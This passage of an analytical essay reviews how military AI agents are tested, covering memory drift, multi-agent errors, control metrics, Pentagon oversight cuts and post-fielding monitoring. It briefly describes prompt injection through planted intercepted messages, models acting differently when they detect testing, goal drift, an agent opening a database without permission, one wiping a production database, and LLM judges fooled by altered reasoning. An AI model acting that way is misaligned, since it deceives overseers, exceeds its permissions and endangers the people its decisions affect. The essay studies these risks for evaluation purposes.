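| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new sequences of actions as they work |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known before deployment | Users can add tools, data feeds and subagents later |
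| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory can link one run to another |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed during the test | Agents reorder priorities and set themselves subgoals |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
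| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | Agents are opaque, change with use and work faster than people can check |

In an assurance case, these assumptions are part of the argument that links the evidence to the claims. An agent can therefore pass a well-run test against a clear criterion, and the result may still be a poor predictor of its behavior in service.

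The review's conclusions come from reasoning about how agents work, not from running an ordinary test on a military agent and then seeing it fail in the field. Richard and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that classified programmes or the unwritten habits of test crews may already deal with some of the problems. Their work is good evidence about what published methods assume, but it can't show how often testers using those methods would be misled.

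### Behaviour that testers cannot list in advance

In one of the review's five invented scenarios, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassignment" and might sample only the harmless one.

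The tester could add a class for units that protect other units shortly before an attack. That would catch this mistake, but only because someone has already thought of it. Richard and colleagues note that testers can list the units and data feeds but not the reassignments an agent might build from them. They recommend defining which proposals the agent has authority to make and testing whether it makes only those.

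An enemy could also manipulate the agent through its inputs. Researchers have shown that a language model may obey instructions hidden in text it retrieves. An enemy who knew that the agent read intercepted messages could plant a correctly formatted one saying that a certain battalion was unfit to fight, and a filter that checks the message's format would let it through.

An agent's choice of sources can also spoil an experiment. If testers degrade a ship's radar to see how the agent responds, the agent may switch to reports from an allied navy. If its picture of the area then gets worse, the testers can't easily tell whether the radar or the allied reports caused the decline. They need repeated runs and a record of every source the agent used.

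Adding tools to an agent after it has been tested creates many untested combinations. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so an agent certified with ten tools and later given ten more could have 145 untested pairs, in addition to untested combinations of three or more.

### Memory and drift

In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It combines reports from radar, sonar, aircraft and allies, decides which source to query next, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next, so an officer coming on duty inherits everything the agent has kept.

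The agent stores its inferences alongside its observations without marking which are which. For example, at midnight it might guess from a weak signal that a fishing boat is a patrol vessel. At four, the new officer sees a patrol vessel on the screen. By eight, the agent may be using that vessel as evidence that a second boat nearby is hostile. Nobody has updated the software, so the configuration records show no change and nothing prompts a new test. Richard and colleagues point out that freezing the agent's memory would keep the earlier test results valid but remove the continuity the navy wanted from the agent.

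Testers must also decide whether to wipe the agent's memory before each trial run. Wiping it keeps the runs separate, but the results then apply only to an agent on its first day of use. If the memory is left in place, each run influences the next, so 100 runs provide less evidence than 100 independent ones, as with the stop commands tested in the same day's weather.

Drift in an agent's goals is harder to recognise than drift in its accuracy. Suppose a commander tells the allocation agent to protect a port, and two days later it proposes moving two supply units there. The agent may have read a new report of damage to the port's fuel tanks, or it may have come to treat "protect the port" as "build up stocks at the port", and the proposal would be the same in either case. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals over long tasks or under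 pressure, and they found no established test that distinguishes such drift from sensible adaptation.

Test results are even weaker evidence when a model detects signs that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in service. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

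### Agents that work in teams

Engineers normally test components first and then concentrate on the connections between them, because a written specification fixes what each component will send. But a language-model agent sends another agent whatever text it has just written, so the tidy sample messages used to test the second agent may not resemble the messages it will receive.

Two subagents can each produce a plan that is sound alone but fails when combined with the other's. If the one planning fuel assumes that a convoy leaves at 18:00 and the one planning air cover assumes 22:00, the convoy travels unprotected for four hours. Testing each plan separately would not reveal the conflict. Agents can also make a mistake sound more certain as they pass it on. One subagent's "possible launcher" might become "launcher" in a summary and "confirmed launcher" in the option that reaches the commander.

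A system can be unsafe even if each model in it is safe on its own. In a 2024 non-military experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, a malicious user combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. That user was deliberately exploiting the combination, so the figures are little evidence of how often agents in a command post would fail together.

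Testing the whole team directly takes many runs because its results vary so much. According to a 2026 study that the review cites, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. A tester who ran each design only once might pick one that did well by chance.

### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims, which cover every group except supervisability. They also survey methods that might provide evidence for each claim.

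A programme can start by limiting the agent's role. Makers of self-driving cars declare the roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle, and sample their test scenarios from those limits. A similar declaration for the allocation agent could cover supply units in one theatre and a dozen named data feeds. Good test results would then support only that use. The limits are harder to maintain in war than in traffic, because an enemy will try to push the agent into untested conditions.

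Testers can judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. An agent might report a ship's position correctly after reading a database it had no permission to open, and a test of the answer alone would pass it. Reading thousands of long records takes people too long, so some researchers use another language model as the judge. The review reports that no judge did well on every type of task in the first expert-annotated benchmark. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use such judges to explore results and choose which runs need attention, but not to certify an agent.

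Software can enforce some rules by checking every action before the agent carries it out. One rule might stop the agent from sending orders to a unit without an officer's approval, and another might block mass deletions. The founder of an AI company, quoted in Defense One, illustrated why this matters with the case of a firm whose agent had wiped a live production database. Like the runtime monitor on the drone, this method can enforce only rules that programmers can write exactly, such as a limit on deleting records. They can't write an exact rule against misunderstanding the commander.

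To check claims about stability, testers first need to distinguish real drift from ordinary variation. They can save copies of the agent's memory at different ages and start many runs from each copy, so they don't have to either wipe the memory or let the runs affect one another. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95 of 100 runs with a fresh memory and in 80 of 100 with a memory three weeks old. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the agent has probably got worse. With only 20 runs from each copy and the same success rates, the margin would be about 20 points, and the testers couldn't tell whether the agent had got worse.

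Testers next have to find which memory changed the agent's behaviour. A log shows only which memories the agent used, so testers can alter one memory and run the task again. If the warship agent stops calling the second boat hostile once they delete its guess about the first, that guess was the source. This works best when the agent records where each memory came from when it stores it, which few current systems do. Even after testers find the memory, someone must still decide whether the agent was wrong to rely on it.

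A correction then has to reach every place where the mistake has spread, in time to affect decisions. Testers could plant a false sighting, let the agent work for six hours, correct the sighting, and search the summaries, the subagents' memories and the current proposals for anything that still depends on the false version. People fail at this too, as reportedly happened with the analyst's note about the school in Minab. An agent can make the problem worse because it draws new conclusions from a false report much faster than a staff section would.

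For teams of agents, the four remaining claims are that:

- tests of the complete team confirm what tests of its members suggested, and explain any difference;
- testers can observe and describe the messages between the agents;
- they can trace a failure to its origin and know how errors spread;
- they can detect abilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test the second and third claims. Testers change a message between two agents, for example by turning "possible" into "confirmed", and follow the change through the team. A published list of 14 ways such teams fail could serve as a checklist. The last claim has the least support. One proposal tracks an agent team's behaviour along 12 dimensions and treats deterioration as a warning, but nobody has validated the thresholds.

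Many of these methods are recent, and none has been validated for military command. Tests could support the ten claims, but they do not yet do so. Some evidence can come only from an agent in use, so a decision to field one has to remain open to revision.

### The assumption the review does not assess

Supervisability is the group closest to human control, since it concerns whether a person can understand the agent and stop it in time. Richard and colleagues identify it and explain how agents weaken it, but leave it out of their assessment. None of the ten claims is that an operator can supervise an agent. A programme could support all ten and still have no evidence for the department's statement that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

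They give two reasons for the omission. Assessing supervision requires experiments with people, which the documents they reviewed did not cover. It also depends on the work on stability, because judging whether officers trust an agent the right amount requires knowing how reliable the agent is. They call supervisability the largest gap and make it a priority for research. Until criteria exist, they write, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator exercises oversight.

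The allocation scenario shows why the presence of officers is not enough to ensure human control. The agent proposes new tasks whenever a unit's status changes, so officers have the least time to review each proposal when the fighting is heaviest, and they may end up approving nearly everything.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret because it rises both when the agent improves and when officers stop checking. Suppose officers approve 976 of every 1,000 proposals. If 20 proposals were bad and officers rejected 14 of them, along with ten good ones, six bad proposals got through. If 100 were bad and officers rejected 20 of them, along with four good ones, 80 got through. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject a proposal and why, but the number of rejections is 24 in both cases. Testers can tell the cases apart only if they know which proposals were bad, as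 they do when they plant the errors themselves.

Programmes can therefore test supervision before there is a complete theory of stability. They could run the trials with seeded errors described earlier, using copies of the agent with memories of different ages, and see whether officers catch as many mistakes with a memory from the third week as with one from the first. A harder version would swap in a drifted memory halfway through a shift without telling anyone. If the officers go on approving at the same rate, they have not noticed that the agent has become less reliable. The results would apply only to the agent and memories tested, but they would still be more than the published record contains.

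### Measuring whether agents follow orders

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring control over military agents continuously, instead of asking only whether a system has a person in the loop. It combines six measures, two of which concern orders, into a composite score.

The measure of interpretation compares what officers meant by their orders with how the agent interpreted them. A panel of officers writes orders in ordinary language and records exactly what each one means. Another team prepares misleading circumstances, such as false intelligence reports. Evaluators infer the agent's interpretation from its actions and, where visible, its reasoning. They assign each order a distance from 0 (the intended meaning) to 1 (a completely different meaning). The score is 1 minus the average distance.

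An average score can mask a serious failure. An agent that understands 19 of 20 orders perfectly but completely misunderstands the order to abort scores 0.95, the same as one that makes trivial errors on all 20. Testers should therefore report the worst result and set a separate pass mark for critical orders. They also need an agreed way to assign the distances, which Sahoo lists as an unsolved problem.

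The second measure is the ratio of the actual change in behaviour to the intended change after a correction. If a commander tells a drone to move all its sensor time away from a false target and it moves only 40%, the ratio is 0.4. A log of acknowledged orders would not show this shortfall, because an agent can accept a correction and then replan so that little changes. Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

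However, the ratio as defined compares the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction. A drone that should turn its camera 30 degrees north but turns it 30 degrees south would score a perfect 1. A better formula would divide the remaining error by the original error and subtract the result from 1. The camera would then score −1, because its error grows from 30 degrees to 60, while the drone that moved 40% of its sensor time would still score 0.4.

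The composite score is the lowest of the six scores. This suits control better than an average would, because understanding an order perfectly doesn't make up for ignoring it.

### A check of Sahoo's example

Sahoo illustrates the measures with eight surveillance drones that watch a river crossing. Twenty-three minutes into the mission, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the drones believe it. At minute 28 the commander tells all of them to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third moves only 40% of its sensor time away. The example is invented, and so are its scores:

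| Measure | Score at minute 28 | Alert if below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of orders | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Effect of corrections | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Agreement between the agents' beliefs and the commander's | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| Remaining allowance for irreversible actions | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| Time since the last confirmed update | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Share of drones that respond and act consistently | 1.00 | 0.7 |
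| Composite (the weakest score) | 0.58 | |

The correction was only 40% effective, but its score is 0.67, above the alert level, because Sahoo divides the ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6. The gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's lowers the composite to 0.58. Without that gap, the composite would have been 0.67 and neither order measure would have raised an alert, although a drone had just ignored most of an order. A caption in the paper wrongly places both the correction score and the belief score below their alert levels.

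Dividing by the target also makes the alert much more lenient than it looks. The score falls below 0.6 only when a moderate correction is less than 36% effective, since 0.36/0.6 is 0.6. Any correction that is at least 60% effective gets the maximum score.

The example applies the formula inconsistently. At minutes 0 and 33, it uses the ratios 0.92 and 0.88 without dividing them. If it treated minute 28 the same way, the correction score and the composite would both be 0.40. The choice of method therefore changes the composite by 0.18, more than many real changes in control might.

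The composite of 0.58 reflected only the belief score and would have been the same if every other score had been perfect, although Sahoo also writes that it reflected the compound effect of two measures getting worse together. Taking the weakest score shows a commander how bad the worst problem is, but not how many problems there are, so the display should show all six scores.

The belief measure counts any large disagreement between agent and commander as a loss of control, even when the agent is right. In the example the commander is right, but aboard the USS Vincennes the machine was right and the crew was wrong, so a large gap in beliefs would have been a useful warning. Disagreement should trigger an alert, but testers should check who was correct before marking an agent down for it.

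None of the thresholds has an empirical basis yet. Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibration, and no data show that control is adequate at 0.61 and inadequate at 0.59. A programme could start collecting such data by running several hundred simulated missions with real operators, recording the scores throughout, and counting how often the operators stopped a mistake in time. If they succeeded as often with a composite score of 0.5 as with 0.9, the score would not be measuring control.

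## Deciding whether to field a system and testing it again in service

After the trials, someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the system to troops. In the United States, several groups contribute to that decision. The manufacturer tests its own product, and government engineers run developmental tests to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The armed services' operational test agencies, which are separate from their weapon programmes, try the system with ordinary crews under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the services, oversees selected programmes, approves their test plans, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. A senior acquisition official then decides whether the programme goes ahead, and some autonomous weapons also need the senior review described earlier.

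Some risk always remains, and an official has to accept it. The department's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires a more senior official to sign for a more serious risk. Testers can report that operators fail to stop one wrongful attack in twenty, but people who answer to the public should decide whether a mission justifies that failure rate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces this division of labour to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy the technical experts' job ends once they have measured the risk.

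Testers need to be independent of the programme's manager, who is under pressure to deliver on time and within budget. Suppose a system that isn't good enough has a 10% chance of passing any one trial by luck. A manager who can run the trial five times and submit the best result has a 41% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9⁵), without falsifying anything. An outside tester can prevent this by fixing the number of trials in advance and reporting all of them.

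Independent testers still need close access to the system. If they arrive only at the end and have no access to the model, they may be impartial but unable to explain why the system failed. In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense tells testers to help write the contracts, so that the government can obtain the manufacturer's training data, trained models and training methods. The programme manager and the testers also appoint a trusted agent to look after the test data.

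### An assurance case for the drone

In the earlier time budget, the armed drone's operator could not stop two attacks at once. Suppose the programme now allows only one drone to attack at a time and runs new trials. Its assurance case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An operator supervising four drones can stop an attack that ought to stop within 30 seconds, in at least 95 cases out of 100 |
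| Evidence about the drone | It obeyed 3,000 stop commands without a failure, including under the enemy's known jamming |
| Evidence about operators | 60 operators each faced one such attack during a night shift, and all 60 stopped it in time; they also let 57 of 60 justified attacks continue |
| Link | The trial used the crews, training, hours, video delay and jamming expected in service |
| Expiry | 40 days for the jamming tests, a year for the operator trial, and sooner if anything in the link changes |

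By the 3/*n* rule, 60 successes support a failure rate below 5%, which is just enough for the claim. A single failure would have raised the upper bound to about 8%, and the programme would have had to run more trials or make a weaker claim.

Reviewers should concentrate on the link. One established method is to write "defeaters", reasons that would break the argument if true. Khlaaf and West cite them as the answer to the common complaint that people who write such cases look only for evidence in their favour. Here a reviewer might write that the operators stayed unusually alert because they knew every session would include an attack to stop. The programme could answer by showing that many sessions had no attack. If it can't, the claim holds only for unusually alert operators.

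Test results go out of date at different rates because some conditions change faster than others. Suppose the enemy introduces a new jamming method every six months on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that at least one appears within *t* months of a test is 1 − e^(−*t*/6), which is 39% after three months and 86% after a year. To keep that chance below 20%, testers must repeat the jamming tests about every 40 days. Operators' ability to read a display changes more slowly, so a yearly trial may be enough. Programmes should also retest whenever they notice a relevant change, but they still need fixed test dates because some changes go unnoticed.

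### What auditors found in Pentagon AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Department of Defense applies its principles for responsible AI. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), officials thought the true number was probably higher. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying the principles into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and processes for each stage of a system's life. EconoTimes reports that 29 of the 64 were unfinished in April 2026.

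The division responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. That is one person for every 126 reported uses, though other parts of the department have their own staff. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors about problems in that period which collaboration could have eased.

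The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The results appear in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and in EconoTimes:

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did its requirements match the department's tenets for responsible AI? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
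| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |

The answers on monitoring are worrying because evidence goes out of date unless someone keeps collecting it. The six offices that had identified risks may be doing better than the four that had not. Software that helps choose targets always carries some risk, so an office that has found none has probably not looked hard enough.

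We can infer little about the other uses from these results. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share from 7% to 65%. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo that the director of the review told NPR was not a binding instruction, so a project could ignore them without breaking a rule. That is a weakness in the rules as much as in the project.

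Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the same audit, describes two further obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, where much targeting work is done. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of its suppliers' proprietary models. A test team facing both problems would lack the department's own tools and have to judge a model it could not inspect.

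The department's organisation also weakens independence. In August 2025 it made its digital and AI office report to the under secretary for research instead of the deputy defence secretary. Officials told GAO that the responsible AI division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment and by reducing policy barriers. Good testing can build trust, but staff whose success depends on adoption will find it hard to recommend delaying a popular tool. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

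### Cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop any work not required by law. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorised posts, but unevenly. According to GAO's tables, the cyber assessment team had nine posts, down from ten before the cuts, while the land warfare team had five, down from 19.

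The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, or because the department had cancelled or merged them, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. Even so, the 45 posts average nearly four programmes each, compared with about two before the cuts. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, some outside their expertise. One of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare, which testers need to understand to judge whether a stop command will get through jamming.

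Many newer systems go through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for prototyping or fielding equipment within five years. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years earlier, it had received $10.6 million to expand that oversight. Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. The services may still test the other 95 or so efforts themselves, and many may not involve AI, but no outside office checks the results and reports to Congress.

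GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk that weapons with undocumented shortcomings will reach troops. It did not identify a case of this, but that is only slightly reassuring because a smaller test office would also discover fewer cases. The reorganisation also removed deputy directors who ranked roughly level with two-star generals, so the office may now find it harder to resist pressure from a service that wants to field a system quickly.

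### The case for speed

In a January 2026 memo, the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Hegseth argued for faster fielding. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo groups testing and certification with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". It orders the under secretary for research to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Read literally, this waiver power could cover much of the directive on autonomous weapons. The memo also calls for a system that can deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

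The best argument for this policy is that delay also kills people. Suppose a new defence against small drones would save ten soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 5%. If the fault would kill 100 people before anyone corrected it, the extra testing would save 15 lives on average, but the delay would lead to 60 deaths. In that case, the army should field the system now. An official who demands more testing rarely has to answer for the 60 deaths, because nobody can say which soldiers would have lived.

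Militaries also learn things from fielding a system that they can't learn from trials. No test team can invent everything a real enemy will try, and Hegseth wants operators' feedback within days and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Waiting for complete certainty would be futile anyway. The Pentagon's developmental test office says in USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. A model that spends two years in testing may also be obsolete by the time it enters service. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, has said that the department has historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, 2026).

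There is good evidence that the department is slow. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a capability, as measured by GAO, has risen to more than 12 years. That figure comes from an assessment of large weapon programmes, so it is weak evidence of how long software takes.

The evidence that testing causes the delay is weaker. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that some fast-track programmes began with immature technology, which held up delivery. Programmes also blame delays on problems discovered during testing, but skipping the test would leave those problems in place. In December 2025 GAO found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly, and that the department would benefit from involving testers early and continuing to ask users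 for feedback. The policies covering most of the department's weapons spending largely lacked these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, all still open in March 2026. The only one rejected outright would have required the Navy's testers to arrange continuing feedback from users, the kind of learning Hegseth's memo calls for.

Some testing rules could be relaxed with little added risk. CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test-safety policies to uncrewed systems, because a crash in testing puts fewer lives at risk than it would with a crew aboard.

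Examples of learning from field use are easier to find for simple weapons. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the bombs guided accurately and worked as intended, and that the operational test office then took them off its oversight list. Fourteen successes alone would show only that the failure rate was probably below 19%, but they confirmed earlier tests under conditions that no test range could copy. It is harder to learn from using an AI system that proposes targets, because a wrong proposal may look like a success. The missile may hit the proposed building, but someone still has to investigate who was inside. People therefore learn from field use only if they record and analyse what happened, and three of the ten offices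 GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems' outputs.

### Testing before fielding as a moral duty

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that a state has a moral duty to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before using them. In their view, preparing for war is justified because it lets a state protect people, but the state must do so in ways that limit the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly. AI adds to both risks. It may fail outside the conditions it was designed for, often without its operators noticing, and it may not be able to explain its recommendations. During a crisis, a rival might also mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack. A state that skips testing therefore exposes people to dangers they never agreed to.

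This exposes a gap in the sum about the drone defence, which treated all lives alike and ignored who bears the risk. The system would protect soldiers in the army that decides whether to field it. If the fault would mainly kill foreign civilians, that army would get the benefit while people outside it bore the risk. The result also depends on how many people the fault could kill. If it could kill 600 instead of 100, the extra testing would save 90 lives on average, more than the 60 lost to delay. The case for speed also depends on how likely a fault is, and only testing can reveal that, so an official who skips testing is relying on a guess.

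Hegseth has summarised his approach as "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense if acquisition risk means wasting money on a product that fails its tests. But a fault that testers would have caught becomes an operational risk once the system reaches the troops.

Regan and Davidovic accept that testers can't examine every situation, and that armies may have to tolerate some failures as long as the system fails without causing harm. They also favour fielding a system gradually, with a few functions at first and more freedom as evidence accumulates, as hospitals do with junior doctors. This would allow much of the learning that Hegseth wants. An army could first use new targeting software to find vehicles for analysts to study, then to propose strikes that a second team checks from scratch, and only later in ordinary operations.

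Their argument is philosophical and includes no data on how many deaths early fielding has caused, but it does show that there are options besides "field it now" and "test it first." Early use is sensible when an army can easily reverse a mistake, as with software that schedules repairs. If a mistake would kill people, the system should pass its operator trial first, unless delay would clearly cause more deaths than the trial could prevent.

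### Whether military AI is lowering safety thresholds

Khlaaf and West make the more political argument that AI companies now use talk of a race with China to justify choosing their own risk limits, which are often vague and weaker than those used in fields such as nuclear power. Engineers in those fields have worked with explicit limits for decades. Starr, for example, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West say that elected representatives, regulators and experts settled such limits openly, even during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

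One of their examples is the safety integrity level, which grades the reliability of a safety function. A function at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level between 0.001% and 0.01%. The drone's assurance case allows operators to miss 5% of the attacks they should stop, which would meet only the lowest level. The comparison is rough because engineers normally apply these levels to equipment, but it shows that a 95% pass mark is modest by the standards of other dangerous industries.

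Khlaaf and West also object to general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a commander can learn little about how well a model will select targets from its high score on puzzles.

Their evidence that standards have fallen is mixed. The January memo supports their claim, since it lists testing among the things that slow fielding and lets a board waive rules. They also cite press reports that the Israeli military used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls despite its known weakness in Arabic, and estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, which would miss children and anyone whose phone was off. If accurate, these reports show that an army relied on poorly tested tools, but showing a decline would require comparing the failure rates allowed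 for similar systems before and after. A list of the rules the Barrier Removal Board has waived would be better evidence about the United States.

They also reject human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Regan and Davidovic, by contrast, want testers to compare each system with the alternatives, including people. A programme can use both a comparison and a fixed limit. The comparison shows whether the new system is better than what the army has now, and the limit rules out systems that are too dangerous, even if the present method is worse.

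Hegseth's 30-day target can still leave time for testing. A test bench can send thousands of stop commands overnight, and 20 operators could complete a ten-hour trial within a week if the crews, scenes and seeded errors were ready beforehand. But an army that updates its models every month or two needs more testers than one that updates them every five years. The Pentagon has cut its operational test office while asking for faster updates.

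### Logs and approval rates

After fielding, the software should record each recommendation, the model version and data behind it, how long the operator took, whether they opened the original images, and what they decided. An operator who rejects a recommendation should also choose a reason from a short list, such as an old image, civilians nearby or a change in the commander's priorities. If most rejections cite old images, the programme should fix its data before concluding that the model is at fault. Testers should exclude rejections due to changed priorities when estimating how often the software is wrong, because those rejections don't reflect software errors.

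As with the agent that reassigned units, a high approval rate may mean that the software is good or that operators have stopped checking it. In this invented example, operators approve 99% of recommendations in both cases:

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Good software, alert operators | Poor software, inattentive operators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 109 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 100 | 100 |
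| Wrong recommendations approved | 9 | 900 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | 46 | 5 |

The logs alone would look the same in both cases, but the seeded errors show the difference. They also help estimate how many real errors got through. If operators catch a share *c* of the seeded errors and correctly reject *R* real ones, the software probably made about *R*/*c* errors in total. That gives 100/0.92, or about 109, for the good software and 100/0.1, or 1,000, for the poor software.

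With only 50 seeded errors, the estimate is rough. Allowing for chance in the catch rate, between 2 and 24 wrong recommendations got through in the first case, and between about 360 and 2,900 in the second. These ranges are still narrow enough to tell the two cases apart. The estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so testers should model them on mistakes the software has actually made.

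Fifty seeded errors in 10,000 recommendations add only half a percentage point to the error rate, so operators have little reason to become suspicious. But fifty errors are too few to judge individual operators. If 20 operators share them, each sees two or three, and a commander who punished an operator for missing two would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

Seeding a live system with deliberate errors is dangerous, because an operator might approve an attack on a bus that testers had labelled as a truck. The software must give each seeded error a hidden mark and block it before it reaches a weapon, and testers should verify this block as thoroughly as the stop command. Seeding is safest in planning work, hours before any strike, with the answer revealed as soon as the operator decides. Units should suspend it during heavy fighting. There is a precedent in airport security, where screening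 machines can insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags to check whether staff notice them.

### When to test again

Under the Department of Defense's manual, programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Their plans must cover changes to the system, such as a new sensor or data feed, and changes in its surroundings and the enemy's methods. Not every change affects all the evidence, so a programme can save time by identifying which claims in the assurance case depend on what has changed.

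| What changed | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The supplier replaces the model that proposes targets | Automated tests, then a trial with operators |
| Enemy | New decoys appear | Recognition tests with those decoys |
| Place | The unit moves from desert to city | Recognition tests with local images, then a trial in the new setting |
| Crew | The unit loses half its analysts | The operator trial at the new workload |

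Regan and Davidovic point out that a long series of small changes can produce what is effectively a new weapon. Testers should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that passed a full trial.

A system or its inputs can change without anyone telling the programme. The manual requires testers to help detect data drift, in which the inputs in service gradually diverge from those in the tests. For example, if the share of vehicles that the software can't identify rises from 2% to 9%, something about the vehicles, the sensors or the weather has probably changed. A supplier might also update a model that it hosts on its own computers. The contract should require notice of such updates, and the programme can run the same few hundred test cases every day to check whether the answers change. These precautions matter most for language models, which the manual's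 procedures do not yet cover and whose behaviour can drift as their memory grows.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is a failure that causes harm, and a near miss is a failure that somebody catches before it does, such as a strike on a school that an analyst cancels minutes before launch. Near misses are more common and just as informative about the software. If operators catch 98% of wrongful strikes, there are 49 near misses for every incident, so a unit that records only incidents loses most of its evidence.

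A useful record of a near miss includes the software version, the place, what the operator saw, the correct answer and how someone noticed the mistake. It also needs the number of times the unit used the system, because six near misses in 200 uses is a far worse rate than six in 20,000. People will report few of their own mistakes if a report can end their career, so the office that collects the reports should be separate from the one that punishes people. The collecting office should still pass on evidence of deliberate wrongdoing.

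A shared repository would let a near miss in one unit trigger a check in every other unit with the same software. GAO reported, however, that the department was not prepared to collect lessons learned from its AI purchases, because its policy did not require this. It was therefore missing chances to share useful contract terms, including ones about testing. The operational test office relies on a contractor's repository for test data, and a halt to a support contract disrupted its access for about two months. The compromise defence bill would create a repository of test data, but trial results can't replace records of what happened in service.

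### Withdrawing a system

Before fielding a system, a programme should decide what would make it withdraw the system, because commanders who depend on it will find reasons to keep it. For the drone, the rule might be that attacks stop if operators fail to halt two wrongful attacks in any month, or if the enemy finds a way to block the stop command. The rule should name an officer who can suspend the system without first asking the programme's manager. It should also specify which functions to suspend, so that if a fault affects only attacks, the drones can continue surveillance while engineers fix it.

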